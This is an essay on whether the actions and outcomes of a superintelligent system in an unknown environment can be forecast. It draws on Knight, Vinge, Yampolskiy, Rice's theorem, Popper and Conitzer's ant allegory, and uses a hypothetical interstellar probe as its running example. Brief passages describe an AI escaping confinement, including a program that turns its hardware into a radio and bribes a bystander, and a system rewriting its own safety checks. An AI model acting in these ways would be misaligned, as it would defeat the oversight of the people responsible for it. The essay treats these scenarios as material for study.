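# Forecasting what a superintelligent system will meet, and how it will cope, in an environment we cannot know

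## What the question asks and what would make an answer useful

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject often want to predict what such a system would do, and what would happen to it, in surroundings that nobody can describe in advance. The task is harder still because the system would understand those surroundings better than they do. Some writers conclude that such speculation is pointless. Others think they can forecast where the system will end up, what it can never do and which broad strategies it will favour, even though they cannot predict its particular moves.

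*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in almost every field, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

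An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, either outperforms all humans by a significant margin or performs optimally. The second condition covers tasks like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, so no system can beat a careful human. A commenter on *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, complained that its discussion shifts between extremely powerful agents and a picture in which most of the difficulties arise earlier, with systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Those earlier systems would not meet the LessWrong definition.

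The environment is everything outside the system that it can observe or act on, or that can affect it. This includes physical laws, resources, information and other agents. People easily define it too narrowly. A tic-tac-toe program's environment includes the computer it runs on and the room around it, not only the nine squares its designer has in mind. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that could switch the computer's transistors so that they act as a radio, escape onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face.

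An encounter is a feature of the environment that the system meets and that affects what it does or achieves. A seam of titanium that the system never finds is part of its environment but is not an encounter. Which features become encounters depends partly on the system's ability. In an example from Arbital, people of the 11th century look at a sketch of an air conditioner. They could follow a plan to cool a house with river water, but they would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because they did not know the facts that make the machine work. Those facts were already part of their environment, but nobody could use them. A forecaster can therefore describe the environment correctly and still miss what a more capable system will encounter in it.

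Greater ability does not always lead to better solutions. Arbital calls a problem "rich" only if extra computing power keeps finding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because a person can explore all of it. A search for a single peak in a perfectly flat valley is not rich either. Nothing on the ground shows which way to go, so a very advanced agent may do no better than a human.

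### Four kinds of ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) asked what a businessman knows when he judges a venture. Anyone can work out before throwing a die that the chance of a six is one in six. An insurer cannot work out the chance of a fire in the same way, but can estimate it by counting fires among similar buildings. Knight used the word "risk" only for cases like these, where the odds are known.

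A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his factory has no such odds. He can list the possible results, but his situation is so unlike any other that no table of past cases gives him their probabilities. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the possibilities can be listed but no well-founded probabilities are available for them. Knight himself saw gradations rather than a sharp line between a uniform group of insurance cases and a unique exercise of judgment, and he doubted that anyone ever judges with no basis of comparison. He also noticed that the manufacturer still forms some degree of confidence and acts on it.

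Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines unawareness as a lack of conception, whereas Knight's cases involve a lack of information. An unaware person has never thought of the possibility. A small change to Knight's example of an urn of red and black balls shows the difference. Someone who knows that the urn holds three red balls for every black one knows the odds. Someone who knows only that both colours are present can list the outcomes but doesn't know their odds, though Knight granted that if this person must bet, he will have to treat the colours as equally likely. If the urn also holds a wasp, a gambler who never considered that it might hold anything but balls is unaware of the wasp, and estimating the proportions more carefully won't keep him from being stung. The Unawareness Project, a research effort in economics, uses "unknown unknowns" for this condition and "known unknowns"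 for cases in which a person can list the outcomes. In ordinary conversation, people use "unknown unknowns" for both.

The remaining kind of ignorance is a failure to see the consequences of what one already knows. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has done the reasoning needed to find the answer, which requires no further observation.

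A superintelligent system would face all four, though in different proportions from its makers. Its largest advantage should be in seeing consequences. Better measurement might also let it replace some known odds with certainties because, as Knight pointed out, identical dice thrown identically must land the same way if nature is uniform. It is harder to judge how much less unawareness the system would have. It would presumably think of more possibilities than people do, but not necessarily all of them.

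### A probe to another star

Suppose engineers send a probe to a planet orbiting a star four light years away. The probe carries mining and manufacturing tools and a superintelligent system with orders to use them to build a telescope there and send the pictures home. Asking Earth a question and getting an answer would take eight years, so the engineers have to decide almost everything before launch, including which tools to pack, how to land, how to word the orders and what to forbid.

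They know a fair amount. They have tested the laws of physics close to home and have good reason to expect the same laws to hold on the planet. They have measured the star's brightness and colour, the length of the planet's year and the planet's approximate mass. They packed the probe, so they know every tool on board.

The makers can also list questions they cannot answer, such as whether the planet has air and how thick it is, whether the ground is solid, how much metal is within reach, how much dust blows about, and whether anything lives there. The unknowns differ in kind. The rate at which cosmic rays corrupt a memory chip is a matter of known odds, because engineers can count the faults in chips that have already flown. Whether anything lives on the planet is Knightian, because the makers can list the possible answers but know of only one inhabited world from which to estimate the odds.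 What the tools on board could make from the local rock is uncertain in the way chess is. The makers know the tools and the chemistry but have not worked out everything the two allow.

To complete the inventory, the makers would need a list of the things nobody on the team has thought of, which they cannot write. Schipper explains that a person may know that there are, in principle, events she is unaware of, but she can never know of a specific event that she is unaware of it. Once an engineer writes an item down, she has thought of it, and it joins the open questions. The list of unthought-of things therefore stays blank, however many there are. The makers can at most add "something not on my list" to their open questions and perhaps give it a probability. Statisticians and philosophers call this a catch-all.

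An outsider can sometimes identify some of what a person has failed to consider. In an example that Schipper takes from earlier work, a firm's shares are priced at $100. Only the owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, and only the potential buyer has thought of an innovation that would add $20. Each knows what the other has missed but is unaware of his own blind spot. The system's makers are in a worse position than either trader. They can expect the system to think of things they missed, but they cannot inspect its blind spots, except where it has inherited theirs.

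### Five things a speculation can deliver

People who speculate about the probe may be offering quite different kinds of answers, and much confusion comes from judging one kind by the standards of another.

| What the speculator offers | An example about the probe | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action forecast: the particular steps the system will take | It will land near the equator and smelt iron first | Any other beginning |
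| Outcome forecast: where the steps will lead, whatever they are | A telescope will be working within fifty years of landing | Fifty years and no telescope |
| Limit: what no system could do there | No picture will reach Earth less than four years after the telescope takes it | One picture that arrives sooner |
| Conditional: if the system meets X, it will do Y | If dust hides the sky from the ground, it will put the telescope in orbit | Dust, and a telescope on the ground |
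| Scenario: one connected course of events | It finds thick cloud, spends decades on a tower and sends its first picture late | Nothing, since the author does not claim that it will happen |

Action forecasts are especially difficult because, as Arbital points out, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player may still be sure that Deep Blue will win. This combination of uncertainty about a smarter agent's next action and confidence in the result is called Vingean uncertainty. The table's conditional about dust can't be tested if the planet turns out to have no dust. A scenario can't be scored, and is useful only for what readers do after thinking it through. For example, engineers who take the cloud story seriously might pack equipment for a tall tower or for an orbit.

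### When a speculation is useful

A speculation is useful if it beats a stated baseline guess or would change a decision. Both halves of this test are familiar to weather forecasters. The meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated the quality of a forecast, which is its match with what happened, from its value, which is the benefit to people who decide something with its help. (He also asked whether forecasters report what they really believe, and called that consistency.)

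The number of correct forecasts is a poor measure of quality without a baseline to compare it with. A guide to checking forecasts from the Australian research body CAWCR gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which the forecaster is right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on only 105 days, so someone who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right on 260, or 71%. The forecaster therefore made 61 mistakes instead of 105. CAWCR uses "skill" to mean accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually random chance, the long-run average or "no change since the last observation". For the probe's planet, a fair baseline is that it resembles the known worlds closest to it in size and warmth. For the system's conduct, a fair baseline is what a competent human crew would do with the same tools and orders. Neither guess is likely to be very good, but a forecaster who names no baseline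 cannot show that a correct answer took any insight.

A forecast can be more or less valuable than its quality suggests. If a computer model predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong villages, CAWCR notes, the forecast is poor by most standard measures but may still be very valuable to whoever has to warn the public. Where missing a rare event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may even be right to predict it more often than it occurs. Similarly, a one per cent chance of life on the planet could justify sterilising all the probe's tools, even though the best single guess would still be that the planet is dead. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote Murphy's view that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and gain it only by influencing their users' decisions.

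Decision theory has an exact version of this idea. The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Let $K$ stand for the possible states of the world, $A$ for the available acts, $e$ for the possible findings of a free inquiry and $U$ for how good each result is. Someone who decides now gets, on average,

$$\max_A \sum_K P(K)\,U(A,K)$$

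and someone who waits for the finding gets

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_A \sum_K P(K \mid e)\,U(A,K).$$

The decider must choose one act for all states in the first expression, but can choose a different act after each finding in the second. The second average can therefore never be lower than the first, and it is higher exactly when some finding with a positive probability would change the choice.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the probe. A parachute landing is worth 100 if the planet has thick air and 0 if it does not. A rocket landing is worth 60 in either case, because the fuel leaves less room for tools. If the chance of thick air is 0.7, the parachute is worth 70 on average, so the makers choose it. If they could first learn whether the air is thick, they would use the parachute when it is and rockets when it is not, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Learning this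 is therefore worth 88 − 70 = 18. Learning the length of the planet's day is worth nothing to this decision if the parachute stays the better choice whatever the answer.

The theorem has two limits that matter on such a journey. First, the inquiry must not disturb what it examines. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match. Second, the theorem requires a given list of states with a probability for each. Under Knightian uncertainty, the figure of 0.7 has no good basis, and under unawareness, the list is incomplete.

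CAWCR uses a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality with little value. The forecast is correct nearly every day, but it fails both parts of the test because the long-run average gives the same answer and no traveller changes plans because of it. Some speculation about superintelligence fails in the same way, such as the claim that the system will meet something its makers did not expect. Hardly anyone would have guessed otherwise. The claim also gives the engineers no reason to prefer one tool to another, and it would matter only if they had been about to launch without spare parts.

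Speculation brings in no new observations, so the makers can only think harder. Skyrms shows that the theorem can still hold, provided the person regards the coming change of mind as learning. If she supposes that reflection will leave her 80% sure of something, then on that supposition she must already be 80% sure of it. People easily meet this condition when they think about a chess problem, but they would not meet it if they expected an evening of drinking to change their minds.

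The two camps disagree about whether thinking about a superintelligence in an unknown environment deserves this kind of trust. An entry by Pablo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, expresses both attitudes. It says that a future with such agents is difficult to predict "or even to conceive", yet that philosophers and computer scientists have argued at length about its dangers and benefits. Sceptics think the difficulty settles the matter, and often cite the barrier that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge saw between human forecasters and whatever follows the arrival of greater minds. On the other side, Arbital's entries say we should expect the system's methods to surprise us, but still make claims about its abilities and the strategies it would share with many other agents. Neither camp has much hope for action forecasts, but they disagree about whether anything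 else in the table does better than a guess.

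## Whether the attempt is pointless from the start

Hardly anyone defends action forecasts, so an argument against them does little to show that the whole exercise is pointless. A sceptic must also show that outcome forecasts, limits and conditionals do no better than a guess, and that working through a scenario never improves a decision. The best-known argument that the exercise is pointless began with a story its author found he could not write.

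### Vinge's wall

In 1966 Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with computer-boosted intelligence. He recalled in his story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987) that he had wanted to follow it with a story about the first human to be enhanced the same way. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge concluded that the creation of greater minds would be "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first published the idea in *Omni* in January 1983.

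Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that science-fiction authors who tried to work out what technology would do were running into "an opaque wall across the future". He argued more generally that people would have to discard their old models when greater-than-human intelligence arrived, an event he called the Singularity. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, whereas people can test a plan in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the rise of humankind. He also thought the difference involved more than speed, and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach a human insight.

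The argument has three premises:

1. People forecast by extending models that they fitted to a world in which humans were the cleverest agents.
2. Those models fail once cleverer agents direct events.
3. People have no other models to use.

If all three are true, people can forecast nothing beyond the wall. But the second is true only of some models. An economist's account of how quickly firms adopt a new machine may well fail, because it depends on how human managers behave. The engineers who sent a probe to another star expect each picture to take at least four years to reach Earth, and that expectation doesn't depend on humans being the cleverest agents.

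Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, collects several replies to Vinge along these lines. The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen argued that forecasters can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid. Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to respond to economic pressures, and expected a single one to spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The expansion forecast is more exposed than Nielsen's exclusions, because it depends on what the system wants. (Vingean uncertainty, as with Deep Blue, supplies another reply.)

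Vinge himself made predictions about what lay beyond the wall. In the 1993 essay he forecast that people would fail to confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did. He also forecast that rules strict enough to control such a mind would leave it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous designs. He urged people to use their freedom to set the initial conditions, although he admitted that they might not know which ones to choose. People have no reason to prefer one set of conditions to another unless they can foresee something about where each leads.

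Vinge's later statements were milder. In an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, with a very sudden transition first and no Singularity second. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the idea now meant little more than big changes following the arrival of superhumans. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge advised his audience to distrust any single grand projection and work out several credible scenarios, though he admitted these would not cover every surprise. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This weaker claim is probably true, and a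 forecaster can accept it by widening her margins of error.

### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes a more exact claim than Vinge did. He holds that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even knowing its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

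The problem with the proof is its inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the same idea more carefully. It is limited to predicting exact moves, in domains too complicated for perfect play, without a machine's help. A reader objected beneath the entry that someone could learn Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its calculations on paper, though the reader conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A person who did it would have predicted the moves without becoming any better at chess. The proof therefore also needs to assume that the person predicts in her head, about as quickly as the system decides.

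Yampolskiy's conclusion is also weaker than it seems. If nobody can predict all of a system's decisions, each forecaster will miss at least one but may still predict most of them. The conclusion would hold even if the probe's system made a thousand decisions and its makers foresaw 990. Nor does predicting a decision always require the skill to make it, since a club chess player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. The makers can also rule out some actions, such as using a drill they left on Earth.

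Yampolskiy grants the main point. He writes that unpredictability does not make "better-than-random statistical analysis" impossible. It limits how well such analysis can do, especially for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain. He suggests measuring the unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, which is the distance between what an observer believed before an event and what she believes after it. In the usual definition, if $h$ runs over the hypotheses she is considering and $d$ is what she observes, the surprise in bits is

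$$S=\sum_h P(h\mid d)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid d)}{P(h)}.$$

Suppose the probe's makers think it equally likely that the system will put its telescope on the ground or in orbit. They then learn that it is building a launcher, and raise the chance of orbit to 0.9. Their surprise about the method is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. If they were 99% sure that some telescope would be working within fifty years, and the news doesn't change that, their surprise about the outcome is zero. So one observation can change a forecast of the method without changing a forecast of the result.

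Yampolskiy adds, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. The rule cannot hold for a game as simple as tic-tac-toe.

### What no test can decide for every program

Some impossibility results in computer science hold regardless of differences in intelligence. Yampolskiy cites one of these, Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. No mechanical procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program will show a given behaviour, such as ever producing a certain output, unless all programs show that behaviour or none do.

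The result goes back to Alan Turing's work on whether programs stop. If a checker could always tell whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. In an essay on predicting the behaviour of AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) extended this to safety. An AI program could carry out an arbitrary computation and start hurting people if the computation stops. Any test that could always tell whether such a program was safe could also tell whether the computation stops, and no test can always do that.

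The fact that no method can settle what every program will do does not imply that nobody can settle what a particular superintelligent program will do. A method that fails on some programs may work on that one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of calculators. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator on every input, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

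Engineers can also design a program to be easy to judge. Suppose the last step of the probe's drill controller replaces any requested speed above 100 turns a second with 100. An engineer can prove that the controller never orders a higher speed without knowing what the millions of lines before that step will compute or whether they will finish. The proof assumes that nothing rewrites the last step. That may be the hardest part to secure with a superintelligent system on board, but it is a question about one machine, not about all possible programs. A checking tool can also be useful if it reports "undetermined" for some programs, because every "safe" and "unsafe" it reports can then be correct.

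Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the theorem seriously. They put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe, and they expect highly intelligent systems to be able to carry out any computation, at least if those systems can store data in their surroundings. Engineers would then need special reasons to trust such a system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum know of no promising way to supply them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, but it matters much less to someone who gives the telescope an 80% chance of working, since she never claimed to have a proof.

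Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's thesis that nobody can find out what some complex programs will do except by running them. Even there, detail and outline can come apart. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy describes, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some cases where the fine detail allowed no shortcut, they could still predict the large-scale pattern. (Chaos, in which tiny errors of measurement grow, limits forecasts for a different reason.)

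Because the theorem is so general, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a second argument, aimed at particular systems:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If someone had a reliable method for predicting whether a highly intelligent system will act safely, the system could use the method to predict those results.
3. So nobody can have such a method.

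They support the second premise by arguing that the method would have to be simpler than the system, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism simpler than itself. They find the first premise intuitively plausible but have no argument for it from first principles. The first premise looks doubtful when the decision is easy. If a stranger offers a doctor a dollar to poison a patient, she knows before weighing the offer that she will refuse. They also accept that an outsider who knew a man's brain in enough detail could predict whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille, although making the prediction would take much more work than making the choice. Since both premises concern certainty, the argument doesn't rule out a method that is right 95% of the time.

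### Discoveries nobody has made yet

A superintelligence would presumably discover a great deal, and a separate philosophical argument holds that discovery rules out prediction. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. He added that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

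In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the middle step with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes a related distinction between prediction and prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer who gives the date of an eclipse is predicting, but someone who describes the physics of the year 2500 is prophesying. Deutsch thinks prophecy tends towards pessimism, because a prophet can see today's problems but not the solutions people have yet to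 find. In 1798, for example, Thomas Malthus expected population to outrun food, but he could not account for the later discoveries that raised the yield of farmland.

Taken strictly, MacIntyre's example shows only that nobody can give the full content of an invention before someone invents it. His Stone Age speaker could safely have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads. Sometimes a forecaster can also predict part of the content. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an atomic weight of about 68 for an element that nobody had seen. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, whose atomic weight is 69.7. Mendeleev could infer from his periodic table that an element was missing and roughly what it would be like, but not where to find it or what anyone would use it for.

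The argument applies to more than the content of discoveries, because discoveries have effects. Deutsch gives an example in an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Astrophysicists can calculate how the Sun will change over billions of years, but only by assuming that nobody interferes. If intelligent beings survive and learn how to alter a star, the colour of the Sun will depend on what they know and what they want. A forecast about something as large and simple as a star can therefore fail because of knowledge that does not exist yet. The orbit of the probe's planet is easy to calculate for the next century. To calculate it over a billion years with a superintelligence living there, we would have to assume that the system could not move planets or did not want to.

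Popper limited his argument in about the right place. He wrote that it refutes the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and he did not object to economists predicting what will happen under stated conditions. New knowledge would have a very wide influence in the case of a superintelligence, so the argument rules out much more there than it does for next year's harvest. It applies least to forecasts that would be the same whichever discoveries the system made. The probe's makers can expect better smelting methods than their own without describing one. They can also be confident that no picture will arrive in less than four years. New physics could in principle overturn that forecast, but centuries of tests support the limit behind it, while a description of the system's future physics has no comparable support.

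### Ants and anteater farms

A harsher argument than Popper's concerns ideas that people could never have, rather than knowledge they might later gain. In the discussion among Finney and colleagues, Vinge thought the coming change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being. A goldfish can't predict what a bank will do next because it has no concept of a bank. If people are to a superintelligence as goldfish are to people, the most important things it could do may involve concepts that no human can form, so no human could forecast them.

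No human author can give an example of an option that humans could not conceive. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer gets around this by putting ants in the place of humans and humans in the place of a superintelligence. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short "memoirs" by those humans. His subject is how to instruct a superintelligence, but the memoirs also show what an ant would miss if it tried to forecast what humans would do.

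In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they are helpless when the colonies begin to die. In the second, the humans enjoy killing anteaters beside nests so much that they breed them on enormous farms and release them near nests. In memoirs three to five, humans learn that a fungus is killing the ants but cannot save them, because they are only allowed to carry on with their usual tasks, pass on information or take actions that an ant would recognise. Later, the humans fill other planets with laboratories for ant safety, while they regard the anthills on Earth as sacred and leave them unaltered. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

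Suppose an ant predicted, in ant terms, that humans would kill any anteater near the nest. The prediction comes true in the second memoir, but an ant that relied on it to feel safe would be badly mistaken, because the humans put the anteaters there. The ant understands every term in its forecast and still goes wrong, for a reason it could not grasp even if someone explained it. This is the sceptic's best evidence in the whole comparison, since it shows that a forecast in simple, familiar terms can still mislead. But an ant that expected its hill to stay as it was would be right in the sixth memoir, without any idea of the laboratories.

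Hal Finney, who took part in the 1998 discussion, argued that even insects have some ability to predict. A butterfly's instincts are a crude model of the world in which a human is a large animal to avoid, and that model often works, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off human beings successfully without knowing anything about human society. Finney concluded that people might predict some aspects of a superior mind's behaviour in the same limited way. The comparison is less comforting than he suggested, because the butterfly's caution evolved over many generations in which less cautious butterflies died, and people who meet their first superintelligence will have had no such trials. He also chose insects that have survived, though humans have destroyed the habitats of many others whose instincts were no worse.

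We also don't know whether people would be in the ant's position. Conitzer finds it hard to believe that superhuman systems will go only slightly beyond what a talented person could follow after a lifetime of study, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its birth. He gives more weight to the possibility of a system that is far better than people at engineering, or simply faster, but understands the world less well in other respects. Such a system would be dangerous but not a superintelligence in the full sense.

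Deutsch rejects the ant comparison. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, so more speed and memory would make up for any advantage another mind had over them. An ant explains nothing, so it differs from a human in kind. Nobody has proved that human understanding extends that far, and Conitzer doubts that anyone could be confident that it does.

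Even if Deutsch is wrong, people differ from ants in that they can suspect they lack a concept, which no ant has ever done as far as anyone knows. People can also reserve some probability for a catch-all that covers what they haven't thought of, though how they should use that probability when making decisions is a separate question. A missing concept does prevent a forecaster from describing what the system will do, and it can make her forecasts of the consequences wrong, but the consequences she cares about may not all depend on something she cannot conceive.

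### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a different complaint in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology. He objected to a habit of reasoning, without claiming that the future is unknowable. A writer opens with a possibility, "if this technology ever allows such-and-such", and continues with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the possibility as something readers must prepare for, and "the imagined future overwhelms the present". People can give ethical attention to only so many things, and Nordmann thought this habit wasted it on remote possibilities instead of real technologies.

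Writing about superintelligence is open to the same charge. Someone might say that if the probe's system learns to copy itself, it could fill the planet with copies, and then discuss at length how such a planet would be governed. The discussion may be sensible, but by the end the reader has forgotten the condition. The remedy is to state the condition with the conclusion and say how likely the condition is. Nordmann's stronger conclusion, that ethicists should turn away from such cases, requires the further premise that remote possibilities deserve little attention. How much attention they deserve depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

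Rebecca Roache replied to this stronger conclusion in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), arguing that if ethicists refused to discuss scenarios that seemed too speculative, research would go ahead without ethical guidance. The timing of the probe's mission supports her argument, because its makers can still change its orders before launch, when everything about the planet is speculative. Once they have solid evidence of what the system does there, their next instruction will take four years to arrive. But her reply does not justify the slide from "if" to "then", and a writer who cares about an unlikely case because the stakes are high has even more reason to state the odds.

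A deeper objection to the same writing comes from David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody could work out by reason alone that fire burns or that bread nourishes. Nobody has watched a superintelligence at work, so a Humean can say that claims about its behaviour rest on long chains of argument with no experience to check them. In his essay "Of Commerce" (1752), Hume warned people who plan their affairs against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. If a forecast needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%.

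The warning that nobody has relevant experience deserves weight, and it should make people less sure both that a superintelligence will be harmless and that it will be a disaster. But it is too strong, because people have watched stronger players beat weaker ones, cleverer species spread among less clever ones, and physical limits hold against everyone who tried to break them. None of these cases is a superintelligence, and forecasters can disagree about how closely each resembles one. Hume's own account of learning from experience also relies on resemblance, because no two fires are identical.

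Hume limited his warning, too. In the next sentence of "Of Commerce" he wrote that speculations about general subjects can hardly be too fine, provided they are correct. He was contrasting a merchant's scheme for a particular venture with the study of what usually happens to trade. The scheme resembles an action forecast or a detailed scenario, while the study resembles a claim about what most systems would do in most surroundings.

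| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's wall | Extending models that assume humans are the cleverest agents | Models that never relied on that assumption |
| Yampolskiy's proof | Predicting every decision unaided and in time | Predicting some decisions, and many outcomes |
| Undecidability | One test that works for every program | Verdicts on particular programs, and probabilities |
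| Popper's growth of knowledge | Describing future discoveries, or anything that depends on which ones occur | Forecasts that hold whatever the system discovers |
| Conitzer's ants | Assuming that a forecast is safe because its terms are familiar | Consequences that do not depend on a missing concept |
| Nordmann's "if" and "then" | Treating a possibility as a fact | Conditionals that keep their "if" and state its odds |
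| Hume's appeal to experience | Confidence in long, untested chains of argument | Short inferences from cases that resemble the new one |

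## Forecasting the outcome without forecasting the actions

The standard example of forecasting an outcome without forecasting the actions comes from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would choose the best one he could find, whichever man was playing. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still predict, and later check, that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

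In Yudkowsky's other example, which involves no contest, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the individual turns, but he expects to reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had started from across town. An astronomer needs to know where a planet is now to predict where it will be, whereas the passenger can predict where he will end up without knowing where the drive begins. The friend doesn't have to be cleverer than he is, but only has to know the streets.

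### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A person can be surer of where a series of steps leads than of the steps themselves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with a thought experiment. A woman is playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves she writes down a probability for every legal move. She needn't predict well. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, she can give each 5%. RandomBlue then takes Deep Blue's place and picks each move at random according to her probabilities, so it plays a move she rated at 5% with a 5% chance.

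Her probabilities for the next move are now the same for both opponents, because RandomBlue picks its moves at random using her probabilities for Deep Blue. But she still expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she becomes more pessimistic, because Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest and so has probably found something she missed. The same move from RandomBlue makes her more hopeful, because it was picked at random and is probably as poor as she thought.

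An example with invented numbers shows where the difference comes from. Suppose her opponent has two plausible moves. A solid move gives it a 60% chance of winning. A strange move gives it a 20% chance, or 90% if there is a hidden combination behind it. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the combination exists. Deep Blue will find the combination if it exists and play the strange move only then, so she expects that move one time in ten. RandomBlue also plays it one time in ten, but at random. To keep everything else equal, assume Deep Blue finishes the game in both cases.

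| Who chooses this move | Opponent's chance of winning beforehand | After the solid move | After the strange move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| RandomBlue | 57% | 60% | 27% |

Unlike RandomBlue's choice, Deep Blue's depends on whether the combination exists. Her list omits this dependence because it shows only how often each move will be played. If she could calculate every line of play, she would already know about the combination and would learn nothing new from the strange move.

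Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restate the argument in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than Deep Blue. They could easily predict that it would beat them, though not which moves it would play. In a footnote they add that Stockfish works out more of what the rules of chess imply than a person does, so a person surprised by one of its moves learns something about chess as well as about Stockfish.

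Chess ratings make it possible to put figures on this. In the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, a player who is rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at about 3,700, more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Against a grandmaster 1,000 points below it, such a program has an expected score of about 0.997. In a thousand games the grandmaster could hope for about three points, perhaps from six draws.

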